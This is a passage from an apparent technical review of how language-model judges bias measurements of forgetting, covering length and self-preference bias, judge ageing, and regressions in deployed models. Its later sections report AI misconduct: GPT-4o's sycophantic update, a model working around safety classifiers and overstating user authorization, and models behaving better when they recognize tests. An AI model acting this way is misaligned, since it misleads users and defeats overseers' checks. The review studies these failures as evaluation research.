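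Position bias varies widely between models. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that swapping the order of two news summaries reversed 25% of GPT-4's preferences, 58% of GPT-3.5's and 89% of Llama 2's. These are all old models, and their rates are weak evidence about a current judge. Researchers can measure the rate for their own judge and checkpoints by running every comparison twice, once in each order.

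### Length

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length by asking each model under evaluation to answer in as much detail as possible, or as concisely as possible while still giving all the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, compared these answers with its own ordinary ones. The table gives the win rates before and after a correction for length.

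| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Ordinary | Ordinary, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

Changing the instruction moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 23% to 64%. The test doesn't hold quality perfectly constant, since a detailed answer may contain something useful that a concise one leaves out. But the model's knowledge and ability were the same in every condition, so a win rate that changes this much is a poor measure of either.

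The correction uses a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's verdict on each prompt:

probability of winning = σ( M + φ × tanh(D / s) + I )

M is the model's general advantage over its opponent, D is how much longer its answer is, and s is the standard deviation of these length differences. The coefficient φ shows how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function keeps the length term between −φ and φ, so each extra word matters less as the length difference grows. I adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities. This average estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

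For example, suppose a judge compares a policy's later answers with its earlier ones, which are all one standard deviation shorter. If M is −0.2, φ is 0.8 and I is zero, the later checkpoint wins σ(−0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76), or about 60% of comparisons. Without the length term, it wins σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the raw win rate shows an improvement when the policy has actually forgotten.

The correction reduced the standard deviation across the three instructions from 25% to 10% of the average. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this gain is modest (p = 0.07). Further terms in the formula could correct for other biases noted in judges, such as a preference for lists.

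GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still had a win rate of only 41.9% after the correction. This could be leftover bias or a real loss of useful detail, and the regression can't separate the two. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare answers as if they had the same length. This assumption is risky in a study of forgetting. If a policy starts leaving steps out of its recipes, its answers become both shorter and worse, and correcting for length may remove part of the loss the study was meant to measure.

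The correction is also unreliable when few answers have similar lengths. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than its opponent and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the basic correction raised it to 25.9% because it attributed the losses to length. Penalizing large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. A simpler method, which averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers separately, did much worse, with a gain of 40.8 points from the same truncation.

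A policy that learns to answer almost everything in a few words could produce similar data without anyone intending it. Researchers should therefore report raw and corrected win rates together, and check that the two checkpoints' answer lengths overlap. Telling the judge to ignore length isn't enough, since telling GPT-4 to ignore position didn't stop it favouring the first answer. The figures above apply only to GPT-4 Turbo, so a newer judge needs its own test with concise and detailed answers.

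### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses more than their quality justifies. It is hard to measure because a strong model's responses may actually be better. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize articles from two news datasets, then had each model compare its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people.

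The experiment controlled for differences in quality by comparing two judges on the same summaries. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summary a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's. If the judges had the same standard and neither favoured itself, the two figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 130%, so at least one judge favours its own summary. In the experiment, the sum was above 100% for every pair of models.

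The models could also recognize their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those by other sources with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on a few hundred articles raised their accuracy above 90%, and their self-preference rose roughly in line with it. The researchers regard this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes self-preference.

In another test, they labelled the summaries with their sources, sometimes falsely. On one dataset, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary was labelled with its own name. The labels had no clear effect in the other dataset or on Llama 2. Hiding the source is an easy precaution, but it can't prevent a judge from favouring text that resembles its own.

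A judge can also seem to favour itself because it can't solve the problem. If it makes the same mistake when answering a question and when marking the answer, it will approve its own wrong answer even without a bias towards its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this with a baseline from models of similar ability. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the correction reduced measured self-preference by almost 99% on average. Five of the 11 models ended at or below zero, but Qwen2.5-72B still scored 20.0%, down from 54.1%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, seven of the 11 still showed significant self-preference.

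Results for newer judges are mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Every judge favoured itself, even those with some of the weakest answers, and neither the order of the answers nor knowledge of who wrote them explained the effect. Part of the cause may be that a model relies on the same beliefs when it answers and when it judges. A model that is wrong about a drug would presumably repeat the error in its answer and then mark correct answers down.

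*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no uniform pattern in the raw scores of ten recent judges. GPT-5.5 rated its own work 0.86 points higher than others' work, and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant difference, and Grok 4.3 rated its own work 0.67 points lower. These gaps include real differences in quality, and the paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared with controls. Two other judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion, which leaves little room to register a small decline.

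Researchers can also check a judge for self-preference by comparing its scores with those of judges from other developers. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same answers. Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo's, while GPT-4 Turbo gave them 32.7%. But Mistral Large also gave the other three models tested higher win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did, by about 7 points on average, so only about 6 points of the 13-point gap look like self-preference. Mistral Large still ranked itself below GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and it ranked the models in the same order as GPT-4 Turbo did.

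### Preference leakage between related models

A policy can benefit from a similar bias even when it isn't the judge. Developers often train policies on responses written by a larger model, and may then use that model, or a closely related one, as the judge. This can give the policy an unfair advantage, called preference leakage, because its training data reflects the judge's preferences.

One possible mechanism is familiarity. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found that judges prefer text with low perplexity, meaning the judge can easily predict its words. A policy trained on the judge's writing would probably produce more low-perplexity text.

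*Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests whether language-model judges favor responses from other models in their own family. No judge scores its own responses, so any bias has to come from the shared family. The study first estimates the effect of a shared family on the verdicts, then adds a measure of the probability the judge assigns to each response to see how much of that effect familiarity can explain.

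*Who Judges Matters* cites two findings that suggest leakage is hard to avoid. Pombal and colleagues (2026) found that judges favoured models from their own family even when they followed a detailed scoring guide. Other work found that judges favour models that behave similarly to them, so even a judge from a different developer may not be fully independent.

Researchers could measure leakage in a particular experiment by training two copies of a policy on the same prompts, one with responses written by model A and the other with responses written by model B. A and B would then each judge the two policies' answers. If A gives the policy trained on its own responses a win rate of 60% and B gives that policy 45%, the 15-point gap can't come from the quality of the answers, because both judges read the same ones. The gap could still reflect a difference in the judges' standards rather than leakage.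 Human raters could show which judge is closer to what people want.

### Style, confidence and fixed replies

Judges can also respond to how confidently an answer is written. Human raters prefer assertive answers, and a judge trained on human preferences may well have learned the same preference. Researchers could test this by writing a confident and a cautious version of each answer, with the same claims in both. They would need to analyse true and false claims separately. Marking down "this may be safe" is a bias if the evidence of safety is clear, but caution improves the answer if the evidence is weak.

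The scoring format can cause errors too. Stureborg and colleagues found that when a judge rates several qualities together, one score influences the next, an effect called anchoring. In COPR, GPT-4 gives five scores in a single reply. If later training made the policy's answers less relevant, GPT-4 might also lower its scores for correctness and coherence, and the policy would seem to have forgotten more than it had. Collecting each score separately would avoid this but would require more calls to the judge. Stureborg and colleagues also found that judges were sensitive to prompt changes that people would consider trivial, so even small edits to the prompt between checkpoints are unsafe.

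Researchers can check the whole procedure by submitting one fixed sentence, such as "Thank you for your question", as the answer to every prompt. This reply should lose almost every comparison. If it scores well, the benchmark is rewarding something other than a useful answer, and a policy could learn to exploit the same weakness. The check should include any statistical corrections, because the truncated answers in the length experiment scored badly until the correction raised their win rate.

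### How a bias distorts backward transfer

By the error identity, a bias distorts measured forgetting only when later training changes the feature that triggers it. Let f be the average amount of some feature in a checkpoint's answers, such as their length, and let b be the number of points the judge adds for each unit of it. If nothing else affects the judge's error, then

measured BWT = true BWT + b × (average change in f on the old tasks)

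The table shows three made-up cases, each with a true BWT of −0.05.

| What later training does | Change in the judge's error | Measured BWT |
|---|---|---|
| Makes answers longer | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Teaches the style of the judge's model family | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Makes answers shorter, because a terse task follows a verbose one | −0.06 | −0.11 |

When answers grow longer, a judge that favours length makes BWT too high and can hide forgetting completely. In the AlpacaEval experiment, asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its win rate by 14 points. If training lengthened a policy's answers with a similar effect, while worse content lowered the win rate by 10 points, the measured win rate would still rise by about 4 points.

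Training on data written by models from the judge's family also makes BWT too high if the new style spreads to answers on the old tasks. BWT is too low if the policy learned from that family's data in the first stage and from human writing in the second, because its answers on the old tasks lose the style the judge favours. The same can happen if the policy belongs to the judge's family, because training on other data may move it away from the family's style. If every stage uses data from the judge's family, the scores may all be too high, but the bias largely cancels out of BWT.

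Training on a terse task after a verbose one makes BWT too low. LifeAlign's sequence ended with short factual answers, so its judge may have exaggerated the forgetting. In the AlpacaEval test, the instruction to be concise lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 27 points before the correction for length and by 8 after it. These figures are only a rough guide to the effect in LifeAlign, which used a different judge that rated answers one at a time. Short answers may also be worse on a task that calls for explanation, and that part of the fall in score would be real forgetting.

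The effects may also cancel if a policy learns from models in the judge's family and starts to write shorter answers, in which case the BWT will be correct by chance. On another old task, where answer length changes less, the same judge could miss a loss.

To estimate the distortion, researchers can write longer and shorter versions of a sample of one checkpoint's answers, keeping the content the same. The change in the judge's scores gives b, and the saved answers from each checkpoint give the change in f. The lengths should be close to those of the real answers, because going from 100 words to 200 may affect the scores far more than going from 900 to 1,000. Researchers also have to check that the rewriting hasn't added or removed anything important.

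### How trained judges age

Some researchers train a smaller model to judge responses, which is cheaper than calling a large general model. Such a judge may do less well on responses from later models than on those in its training data. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with difficult mathematics problems. Each comparison contained one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model, so the judge could not succeed by preferring one model's style. It had to choose the correct solution whichever of the two was shown first, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

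The researchers divided the models that wrote the solutions into a weaker, generally older group and a stronger, generally newer one. The older group solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer group solved 42% to 50%. The researchers trained judges on solutions from one group or the other. All nine judges trained on the older group did worse on the newer group's solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. On MMLU-Pro, a set of harder multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the drops were smaller, from 0.1 to 1.8 points.

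The decline isn't due to ageing alone, because the three models used as judges scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the newer solutions even before any training, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Better evidence of ageing comes from comparing how accurately differently trained judges assess the same newer solutions. The table gives their accuracy on questions not used in training, with DPO as the training method.

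| Judge | Trained on older solutions | Then trained on newer ones | Trained only on newer ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Retraining from scratch on only the newer solutions raised accuracy by 4.3 to 7.0 points over the old judges. Continual training, which trains an old judge further on the newer solutions, gained 3.3 points for Llama and almost nothing for Ministral and Mistral. Singh and colleagues conclude that continual training largely removes the advantage of retraining from scratch, but the retrained judges were still about 4 points more accurate. The near-zero values they cite for Ministral and Mistral are the gains from continual training over the old judges. The comparison is also uneven, because the continually trained judges went through the newer solutions once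 and the retrained ones three times.

Judges can also forget. After continual training, accuracy on the older solutions rose by 0.7 points for Llama but fell by 1.1 for Ministral and 1.7 for Mistral. These small changes are the judges' own BWT.

New questions caused a larger problem for some judges. Those trained on newer solutions were 2.8, 5.5 and 9.4 points less accurate on new questions than on questions from their training data, even though the solutions were new in both cases, and the largest judge had the biggest drop. A judge's accuracy on familiar questions is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on a new test set.

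A judge that becomes less accurate over time can make later forgetting look milder, because random mistakes shrink the measured gap between two checkpoints' win rates. If the judge chooses the better answer with probability p, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 2p − 1. At 85% accuracy, a true 20-point gap is measured as 14 points. If accuracy falls to 75% as the policy's answers become less like the judge's training data, the same gap is measured as 10 points. A developer could conclude that forgetting had slowed when only the judge's accuracy had changed.

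In the experiment, judges trained only on newer solutions did nearly as well on older solutions as the old judges did, with differences of +0.2, +0.7 and −2.3 points. This suggests that retraining a judge on recent responses is a practical remedy, because the retrained judge can also rescore saved answers from earlier checkpoints.

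## Evidence from updates to deployed models

Companies regularly retrain the models behind their products, and an update can weaken something the previous version did well. These updates are less controlled than the experiments because developers change many things at once, and developers publish only some of their results. But the evidence comes from models in everyday use, and in one well-documented case the measures gave conflicting results before the release.

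### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained the failure briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

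OpenAI trains ChatGPT models from a pre-trained model using much the same steps as RLHF, but with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

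For example, suppose the reward signals give an honest reply 0.30 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that difference by 0.12. With any two of the changes, the honest reply still scores 0.06 higher, but with all three, the flattering reply scores 0.06 higher. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and separate tests would miss such a reversal.

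OpenAI also tests the combined model before release. In some of these tests, called A/B tests, a small number of users try the new version, and the company compares their reactions with reactions to the old one.

| Measure | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for mathematics, programming, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
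| A/B tests | Users' ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Open-ended conversations with the model | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly malicious requests, plus subjects such as suicide and health | No specific test of sycophancy |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but testers didn't explicitly flag it in hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The update's scores were favourable, and OpenAI released it because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had shown that the release was a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

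The A/B tests were a weak check on the new reward signal because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the model and, along with other measures, to judge it. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, the reward and the test result rise together. Researchers use a reference reward model to reduce this problem. The tests also recorded mostly immediate reactions, so they could miss someone who enjoyed praise for a poor business plan and regretted it months later. In its first account, OpenAI says that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

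The expert testers came closest to detecting the fault, but this one case can't show that expert impressions are generally more reliable than scores. That depends on how often testers also felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, which OpenAI doesn't report.

Neither account includes a controlled comparison, so the cause remains uncertain. To isolate the effect of the user ratings, OpenAI would have to train two versions that differ only in whether training used those ratings. Raters could then judge both versions' answers to the same prompts without knowing which version wrote which. Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight versions.

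It is also unclear whether this was forgetting in the strict sense. If OpenAI trained the April version from a pre-trained model rather than from the previous version, as its general description suggests, the new version learned a different balance from the start and did not lose restraint it had already learned. Users would see the same regression either way, but a method that protects an existing policy during further training would have helped only if OpenAI had continued training the previous version.

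OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised sycophancy tests before release, broader offline evaluations and a trial phase for volunteers. It said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

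### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

In 2023, many enthusiasts became convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared that year's March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. The models are now only of historical interest, but the programming results clearly show how a change of format can look like a loss of ability.

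The researchers sent each answer unedited to LeetCode, a website that runs programs against tests. GPT-4 solved 52% of the 50 problems in March and only 10% in June. The June version had started to put markers around its programs, probably so that they would display neatly in a chat window, and the markers stopped the programs from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, GPT-4's score rose from 52% to 70%. The error identity separates the two effects, in percentage points:

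| Model | Measured change | Change in the code itself | Change in error due to format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −42 | +18 | −60 |
| GPT-3.5 | −20 | +2 | −22 |

GPT-4's 18-point gain amounts to nine problems, so it is less certain than the effect of the format. The format still mattered to users, because the prompt had asked for only the code and any software that ran the answers directly would have stopped working.

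Changes in format can also exaggerate an improvement. On questions that required searching Wikipedia for several facts, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example, the March version found the right answer but didn't put it in the format the search software required, so part of the apparent gain probably came from better formatting.

In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the first version of the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model may have an ability but not use it in response to a particular prompt. They expected capabilities to stay largely the same because models acquire them in pre-training, which companies don't repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning happens regularly and can bring out or suppress an ability.

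Narayanan and Kapoor also criticized a task in which the models had to say whether a number was prime. All 500 numbers in the first version of the study were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version was doing the calculation, so a test with only prime numbers would show a large drop in accuracy when the model had only changed its usual guess.

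The revised study includes 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results probably differ because the researchers tested different kinds of composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes above 30. Chen and colleagues drew composite numbers at random from 1,000 to 20,000. More than half of the composite numbers in that range are even, so the March version could often answer correctly from the last digit.

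The June version had also stopped showing any reasoning, although the prompt told it to think step by step. Its responses averaged 3.9 characters, compared with 638.3 in March. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the March version's advantage came from reasoning step by step.

This supports the distinction between capability and behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the June version could still reason as well as before. Testing that would have required other prompts or brief retraining, as in the experiments on spurious forgetting. Harmon and colleagues have since found that fine-tuning can make a model forget some knowledge from pre-training, so it doesn't always leave capabilities intact. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the two kinds of change can affect users in much the same way, because a prompt that used to work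 may fail in either case.

Other declines may have been deliberate. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, which looks like an improvement in safety. It also answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. Whether the second drop is an improvement depends on whether people want a chatbot to give opinions.

For GPT-3.5, the researchers measured how much the survey answers varied by chance. When they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers differed, far more than chance would explain.

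### Audits of successive releases

By 2026, developers were using language-model judges to compare the alignment of successive releases. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs what it calls an automated behavioral audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In each session, an investigator model plays the user and makes up the results of any tool calls. It can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A separate judge model scores the tested model's behaviour on about 30 dimensions covering safety, honesty and character.

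Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed that the later Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorization it couldn't verify, but was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task.

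Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 5, which belongs to a different line of models, but better than its predecessor, Mythos 5. The comparison with Opus 5 matters to a user choosing among Anthropic's models. The comparison with Mythos 5 is closer to a test of forgetting, although the two models may differ in much more than a stage of alignment.

A higher risk rating doesn't necessarily mean worse alignment either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Sonnet 5 is also more capable, and a more capable model could do more harm with the same tendencies.

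OpenAI's models have also regressed on some tests, including one of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI reported scores of 97.1% for GPT-5.2-Thinking, 99.8% for GPT-5.4-Thinking and 96.3% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 3.5 points below GPT-5.4-Thinking but only 0.8 points below GPT-5.2-Thinking, so the size of the loss depends on which earlier model is the baseline, as it does with BWT and the forgetting measure. If the scores are the percentage of attacks that failed, the percentage that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7% between the last two models. Mowshowitz considers 99.8% too high for a realistic test.

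Audits that use a language-model judge also depend on the judge making similar errors on both releases. Human raters could check this by grading a sample of sessions from each model.

A model's score can also improve because the model gets better at recognizing tests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the sessions that it recognizes as tests and in 6% of the others. If one version recognizes 20% of the tests and the next recognizes 60%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 5.2% to 3.6%, even though users would see no improvement.

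Audits can easily miss rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs in one session in 10,000 has only about a 21% chance of appearing at least once in 2,300 sessions. Anthropic monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found rare cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. In some of them, the model overstated what the user had authorized.

### Judges that change or disappear

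Researchers who use a commercial model as a judge depend on the company to keep it available and unchanged. A fixed version is called a snapshot and usually has a date in its name. An alias is a more general name that points to a snapshot the company chooses. For example, OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists gpt-4 as an alias for gpt-4-0613, the snapshot from June 2023. If a company redirects an alias between two stages of an experiment, the judge changes even though the researchers' code stays the same.

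In the 2023 study, GPT-4 followed instructions to put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets 99.5% of the time in March but only 0.5% in June, when it capitalized the answers. An evaluation program that looks for an exact form of words could have missed nearly every verdict from the June version. If the program counted missing verdicts as ties, an earlier checkpoint's lead of 60% to 40% would have almost disappeared, along with the evidence of forgetting.

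Snapshots don't change, but companies withdraw them. The table shows the status of the main GPT-4 versions in OpenAI's API, the service researchers' programs use to access the models.

| Snapshot | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March or 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 23 October 2026 |
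| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI listed gpt-4-1106-preview under both 2026 dates, but a user in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* (2026) reported that it was no longer available after March. Batista (2026) confirms in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI switched off old GPT-4 versions on 23 October. The judges in many of the experiments described earlier are therefore no longer generally available, including GPT-4 in the MT-Bench study and GPT-4 Turbo in the tests of length bias.

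OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, but in a notice dated 14 October 2026 it gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A study of several training stages could easily take longer than that. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown.

A model's old name may also still appear after the model is withdrawn. The automation platform Make warned in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that its menus might still show the names of withdrawn GPT-4 versions while GPT-4.1 handled the requests. A researcher who copied the judge's name from such a menu would report the wrong model.

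Withdrawing a judge makes it hard to compare results from different years, just as updating a reward model does. Suppose that in 2024 a GPT-4 judge gave a policy's answers an average score of 0.80 after the first task, and in 2027 a newer judge gives the latest checkpoint's answers 0.72. If the developers saved the old answers and the newer judge gives them 0.70, the policy has improved by 0.02 by the newer judge's standard. Without the old answers or the old checkpoint, the developers can't tell how much of the fall came from the change of judge.

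The same problem affects comparisons between methods. A new method's win rate under a 2026 judge isn't comparable with an older method's published win rate under GPT-4, so researchers need to rescore both sets of responses with the same judge. Chen and colleagues released all their prompts and responses, so others can still rescore them. Researchers can also keep their own copy of an open judge model, such as the Llama-3.1-70B model that Janiak and colleagues used. They then control when the judge changes, though it may still become less accurate on responses from newer policies.

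The withdrawals also limit what outsiders can learn about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The dated snapshots that remained in the API until January 2027 were from 2024, before the April update, so outside researchers can't use them for the missing comparison.

### Systems that learn after release

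Researchers who compare checkpoints in a score table assume that each one stays fixed while they test it. That assumption would fail for a model whose weights kept changing as people used it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so the assistant might gradually learn to refuse less, even if nobody was trying to make it unsafe. Its pre-release safety evaluation would then no longer describe the model in use.

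In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considered continual learning at this scale some way off for leading models. Kongsilp's shopping models, which trained every night, are a small-scale example, and some collapsed after a single night. The initiative suggests measures such as logging what a model learns and limiting how far it may drift before developers must evaluate it again. To measure forgetting, developers would also have to save copies of the model at regular intervals, since there would be no separate training stages to compare.

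Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current evaluations cost too much to run continually. A model might also adapt to repeated tests, especially if the results become part of its training. One possible response is metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model behaves consistently when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. The test doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer, but a chatbot that had lost its safety training could still pass by complying with every version of a harmful request.

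## Combining judge scores with human ratings

A small sample of human ratings can correct the average of thousands of judge scores. People rate some of the responses that the judge has scored, and researchers use the differences to adjust the average. The adjustment is valid only for the kind of responses that people rated, so it may not hold when measuring forgetting, because later training changes the responses.

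### Correcting a win rate

Suppose each checkpoint's answers to old questions compete against answers from one fixed opponent. The true win rate θ is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the checkpoint's answer. The judge's sensitivity is the share of those wins that it also calls wins, and its specificity is the share of the losses that it also calls losses. The judge's observed win rate is made up of the wins it recognizes and the losses it mistakes for wins:

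observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. The denominator, called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the observed change is the true change multiplied by this index.

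In the made-up example below, the policy has forgotten nothing, but the style of its later answers causes the judge to mislabel more of the losses as wins.

| | After task 1 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Observed win rate | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Corrected with each checkpoint's own error rates | 0.60 | 0.60 |
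| Corrected with the error rates from after task 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The judge's raw scores show a false backward transfer of +0.04. Correcting the scores at both checkpoints with the old error rates raises this false gain to +0.06. Researchers therefore have to validate the judge at each checkpoint.

In this example, the judge's overall agreement with people falls only from 83% to 79%, which might not cause concern. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with an agreement rate of r can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. At 85% agreement, each score could be off by 15 points in either direction, so in the worst case the judge could reverse a difference of almost 30 points between two checkpoints. Agreement would have to exceed 97.5% at both checkpoints to guarantee, by itself, that a five-point fall shows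 up as a fall in the judge's scores.

### What happens when researchers reuse old error rates

Measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to every checkpoint would reduce the need for human ratings, which are expensive. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on two different models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The correct options were known, so Fiedler could compare every estimate with the truth. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judge's errors and the rest for the test.

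These are the results for biology, in percent:

| Estimate | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6 | 71.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw score | 69.9 | 82.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4 | 57.7 | −33.0 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 57.5 | 57.7 | −0.2 |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It wrongly put the weaker model 13 points ahead, and correcting both models with the same error rates widened that lead to 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false lead, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. The correction divides by the judge's index, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, so it magnified sampling error.

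The judge did better on mathematics, and its indices for the two models did not differ significantly. The shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points when the models were practically tied. A non-significant difference in error rates therefore doesn't justify using the same rates for both models. Two checkpoints of one policy are probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the judge's errors may change less between them, but researchers can't know this without checking.

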